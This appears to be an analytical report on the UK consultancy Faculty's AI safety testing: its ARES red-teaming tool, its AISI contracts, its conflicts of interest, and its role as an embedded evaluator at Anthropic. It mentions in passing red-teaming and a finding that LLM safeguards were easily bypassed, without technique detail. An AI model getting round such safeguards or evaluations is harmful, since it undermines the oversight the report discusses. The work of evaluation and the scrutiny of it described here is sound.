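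Faculty has published more about testing it did for another funder, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. *Beyond manual red teaming* (Clarke, 2026) describes ARES, a tool Faculty built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. ARES holds many test conversations with a model and scores them so that experts can review the riskiest. Seven biology experts tested two models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B, with ARES and with an ordinary chat interface. They held a median of five conversations per session with the ordinary interface, while ARES gave them hundreds across their sessions. Risk scores were generally higher with ARES, but not all the increases were statistically significant, and Clarke warned that the sample was small and that the set-up itself might have raised the scores.

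Clarke specified the models, the number of testers and the comparison, so readers can judge that experiment, which they cannot do with the 2023 safeguards result. Clarke did not mention AISI, so it is unclear whether ARES draws on the 2024 jailbreaking pipeline.

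## Can a firm with other clients be an independent evaluator?

While AISI was paying Faculty to look for weaknesses in AI systems, Faculty was also making money from OpenAI's models. This is an organisational conflict of interest, which exists when a contractor's other business could bias its work or let it profit from what it learns, even if everyone involved behaves well.

### The Guardian report

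On 7 January 2025, Jolly reported in the Guardian that Faculty was reselling OpenAI's models and working on AI for military drones while it tested models for AISI. Hadean, a British start-up, had announced that it was working with Faculty on identifying subjects, tracking moving objects and exploring autonomous swarms. Jolly understood that this work did not include weapons targeting. Faculty would not say whether it was working on drones that could use lethal force, citing confidentiality agreements. Rainbow Radio also carried the full article, as *British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones* (2025).

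Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, told the Guardian that firms with as many AI interests as Faculty "have questions to answer". He wanted to know how they kept their advice to AISI unbiased, and how they avoided exploiting what they learned there in their other business.

The risk of biased advice comes mainly from Faculty's reselling of OpenAI models, which customers are more likely to buy if they trust them. If Faculty mapped the ways to attack an OpenAI product and left out an embarrassing one, AISI might never test for it. This could happen without anyone lying, because such a survey involves many small judgements about which weaknesses are serious enough to include. Faculty could also have an incentive to exaggerate weaknesses, since a firm that sells safety testing gains when its client is worried.

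A contractor also gains inside knowledge of which attacks work and what AISI is worried about. It could use this to sell security advice, or to help a developer prepare for AISI's tests.

Faculty's drone work, which made the headline, is the weaker part of the case that the firm is biased, because its income from defence work does not depend on how a commercial chatbot performs in a government test. Defence customers might value knowledge of how to defeat a model's safeguards, but there is no public evidence that Faculty passed any on.

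Faculty's ties to OpenAI went beyond reselling. It did not disclose which companies' models it had tested, but according to the article on Rainbow Radio, it had tested OpenAI's o1 before release. The article does not state who commissioned that test. Faculty's spokesperson said that both governments and model developers trusted the firm to make frontier AI safe, so it may have been testing one company's products for two clients. Natalie Bennett, a Green party peer, described Faculty as "doing both roles at the same time", poacher and gamekeeper.

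### The replies

Faculty's spokesperson said that it had worked on AI safety for a decade, had "rigorous ethical policies and internal processes" and followed the Ministry of Defence's ethical guidelines on AI. This was a weak reply to Sanchez-Graells. It did not say, for example, whether the people who tested models for AISI worked in a separate team from those who sold OpenAI's products. DSIT declined to comment because it would not discuss individual commercial contracts in detail.

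Faculty does not develop its own model, which rules out the most obvious conflict of interest. The government had earlier defended the firm on this ground, saying that "crucially, they are not conflicted through the development of their own model". But a firm that sells services based on other companies' models also has an interest in those models' reputation.

The Guardian disclosed a small conflict of interest of its own. Its ultimate owner, the Scott Trust, had invested in Mercuri VC, a minority shareholder in Faculty. If that investment affected the newspaper's coverage, it should have made it gentler on Faculty.

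Nobody has published evidence that Faculty skewed its work for AISI. The one published finding credited to the firm, that users could easily bypass LLM safeguards, was unflattering to developers. But it is only weak evidence of independence, because AISI withheld the models' names and so no particular company lost sales over it. AISI also published so little of Faculty's work that outsiders would have had almost no chance to notice a bias.

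Earlier disputes about Faculty concerned political favour. Dominic Cummings, who ran the Vote Leave campaign and later advised Boris Johnson in Downing Street, gave Faculty government work during the pandemic and included Warner in meetings of the government's scientific advisory panel. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, investigated pandemic contracts in 2020. In the cases it examined, it found that ministers with potential conflicts had properly declared their interests, and found no evidence that they had taken part in procurement decisions. Because that finding is about politicians, it has no bearing on whether Faculty's other clients could influence its advice.

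### Why hire such a firm anyway?

A consultancy can offer the scarce skills the Taskforce needed quickly, as well as knowledge of how organisations use models day to day, which a laboratory researcher may lack. For example, a bank's chatbot may be connected to customer records and internal software, and testing the model alone would miss weaknesses in those connections.

Having many clients can even protect an evaluator's independence. Faculty had sales of £32 million in the year to March 2024, and its two AISI contracts from that period were worth about 5% of this. It could have told AISI something unwelcome while risking only a small share of its sales. A small testing group with a single funder would be taking a much bigger risk. But AISI was also in a weak position, since Faculty had far more to gain from its other customers.

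### What AISI could do about it

AISI had some protection against biased advice because it chose the tasks. For the November 2024 mapping study, civil servants had decided what they wanted to know and how they would use it. Faculty could not steer the research towards a rival's products as easily as it could have with an open-ended grant. But AISI still relied on Faculty for the answers, and an omission from a list of attacks is hard to spot.

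AISI had hired Pattern Labs to devise new attacks and had its own Safeguards team, so other people might notice a gap in Faculty's map. The December 2024 order also required weekly meetings and reports, which gave officials regular chances to question Faculty's judgements. How well this worked depends on how closely AISI checked Faculty's work, and AISI has not published an account of that.

AISI's main published protection against misuse of inside knowledge is its ownership of the intellectual property under the December order. DSIT's terms give Faculty a perpetual licence to reuse the work, but Faculty must notify AISI first, and AISI may refuse if it has a reasonable justification.

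If Faculty built an attack tool under this order and later wanted to run it for a private client, it would have to tell AISI first. AISI could probably refuse if the job would expose its test methods. Refusing just because it disliked the client might be harder, but the order form doesn't define "reasonable justification".

The clause does not prevent biased advice, because a firm can slant a report's conclusions and still hand over full ownership of it. It also only partly protects against misuse of knowledge, since an engineer may remember which kind of attack worked even if AISI owns the tools and datasets. AISI relies on Faculty to report its own plans for reuse, which goes ahead by default. The clause covers only work done under that one order.

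This is the order's only special term, so DSIT added nothing specific about Faculty's other clients. Any general duty to disclose conflicts of interest would be in the government's standard Core Terms, which form part of the contract. If Faculty disclosed a conflict to DSIT, officials could keep it off the affected task. But the disclosure would not reassure anyone outside the department unless DSIT published it, and DSIT would not discuss the subject in January 2025.

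### Accenture buys Faculty

Faculty's commercial ties grew much larger on 6 January 2026, when Accenture, a global consultancy, agreed to buy the firm for an undisclosed price, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). Faculty's staff of about 400 were to join Accenture, and Warner was to become Accenture's chief technology officer.

Accenture had tied part of its business to Anthropic a month earlier. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and training for about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, its AI model. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Claude Code, a programming tool. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this Anthropic's largest deployment ever. The two companies also planned to sell joint products to banks, health companies and public bodies.

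Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Selling both companies' models may make Accenture less likely to favour one over the other. It also gives Accenture a reason to avoid any conclusion that would deter businesses from using frontier models altogether.

### Inside Anthropic

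On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty leading the work. An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, whereas an outside tester usually gets only limited access to a model. Anthropic promised access comparable to an employee's. Evaluators would observe models during training, follow release decisions and talk directly to staff. Faculty's work would include red-teaming, testing safeguards and assessing alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

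Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in AI model evaluation over five years, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026). The money is meant to build capacity, not to pay for a contract, and it is unclear how much will go towards testing Anthropic's own models. Accenture's share suggests that it sees evaluation as a business to expand, probably with other AI companies as customers.

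Anthropic called the evaluation independent and argued that it would make the company's safety claims easier to verify, while Anthropic remained responsible for the models. It said Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI was an advantage. It also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would pay for the work directly, although the company wrote that pooled or government funding would be better. Neither kind of funding existed yet.

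### What the critics asked for

On the same day, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published their own conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The group welcomed embedded evaluation but wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. They wrote that AI companies should embed several organisations, and should not own them or make their payment depend on the findings.

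Anthropic's choice is very hard to reconcile with the signatories' condition that evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with the company they assess. The letter does not mention Accenture, but a joint business group and Anthropic's largest deployment of Claude Code are significant business in any ordinary sense. If Faculty published a damning report on Claude, it would harm a product that its owner, Accenture, sells.

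Some signatories have an interest in this rule, including the heads of Transluce and FAR.AI, research groups that test AI models and would face less competition if companies could not hire large consultancies. Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the forum's twelve member organisations are themselves closely tied to the AI industry through their donors and staff. One example was Page Hedley, who used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and now runs Guidelight, a member organisation.

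The forum has a standard for evaluators, AEF-1, which the letter's signatories cited as a model. Bak-Coleman's second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), lists gaps in the standard's rules on conflicts of interest. The rules do not cover recent employment at an AI company or pending job offers, and they allow donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. They also cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

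Bak-Coleman's criticism makes it hard to believe that any available evaluator is free of conflicts, but some have more conflicts than others. A non-profit that wants to be invited back has one reason to please Anthropic. Faculty has the same reason, and its owner also has sales of Claude to protect.

### Who pays, who sets the tests and who may publish

| | Faculty's AISI contracts | Faculty's work at Anthropic |
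|---|---|---|
| Who pays | DSIT | Anthropic |
| Who sets the tests | AISI set the subjects; the division of detailed choices is mostly unpublished | Anthropic announced the broad areas; the details were unsettled in September 2026 |
| Who may publish | AISI published selected findings and owns the work under the December 2024 order | Disputed; Anthropic keeps a right to approve reports by evaluators new to it |
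| What Faculty can see | Unpublished | Access comparable to an employee's |

The clearest difference is who pays. Under the state contracts, the government wanted to know the models' weaknesses, and the companies whose models were tested did not pay. Anthropic pays for an assessment of itself. It may want to hear bad news in private so it can fix the problem, but it has much less reason to want that news made public before customers and investors have made up their minds.

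That makes the right to publish especially important. In September Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised "editorial independence". A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The parties were discussing whether company staff should observe evaluators at work, and whether to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

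The fear is reasonable, particularly when the evaluator's owner also works with OpenAI. But a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. For instance, a detail of how Anthropic trains a model might explain why the model behaves dangerously. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

Anthropic disputed part of the story, saying that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. But a firm new to Anthropic may need the company's approval for its reports until the firm is familiar with the models, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. It is unclear whether Faculty counts as new. Accenture is a long-standing business partner, but that is not the same as experience evaluating Claude. If the rule applies, Anthropic can hold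 back a report by a firm it pays, which falls far short of what Amodei promised.

Anthropic has since let in an evaluator with fewer commercial ties. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that AISI worked with in its early days, would examine its systems from inside its offices. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. The power to remove particular details is easier to defend than the power to approve a whole report, provided readers can see where the cuts are. METR's work also gives Anthropic a second set of findings to compare with Faculty's, which was one of the requests in the letter.

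OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### Does Faculty still work for AISI?

There is no public sign that Faculty still works with AISI. In January 2025 the Guardian reported that Faculty was still working closely with AISI. The latest known order, from December 2024, would have ended by about mid-2025 even with its optional extension, if work began soon after the order date. AISI may have extended it or bought more work without a public notice, so the relationship may not be over.

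On 9 September 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, almost certainly AISI. Nine days later, Anthropic promised Accenture's evaluators access comparable to an employee's. AISI is more independent than Accenture because it does not sell Claude, but it can only test models it has access to.

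The December 2024 clause could still matter if Faculty wants to use its AISI work inside Anthropic. For example, AISI could object if the work would show Anthropic how AISI tests its models.
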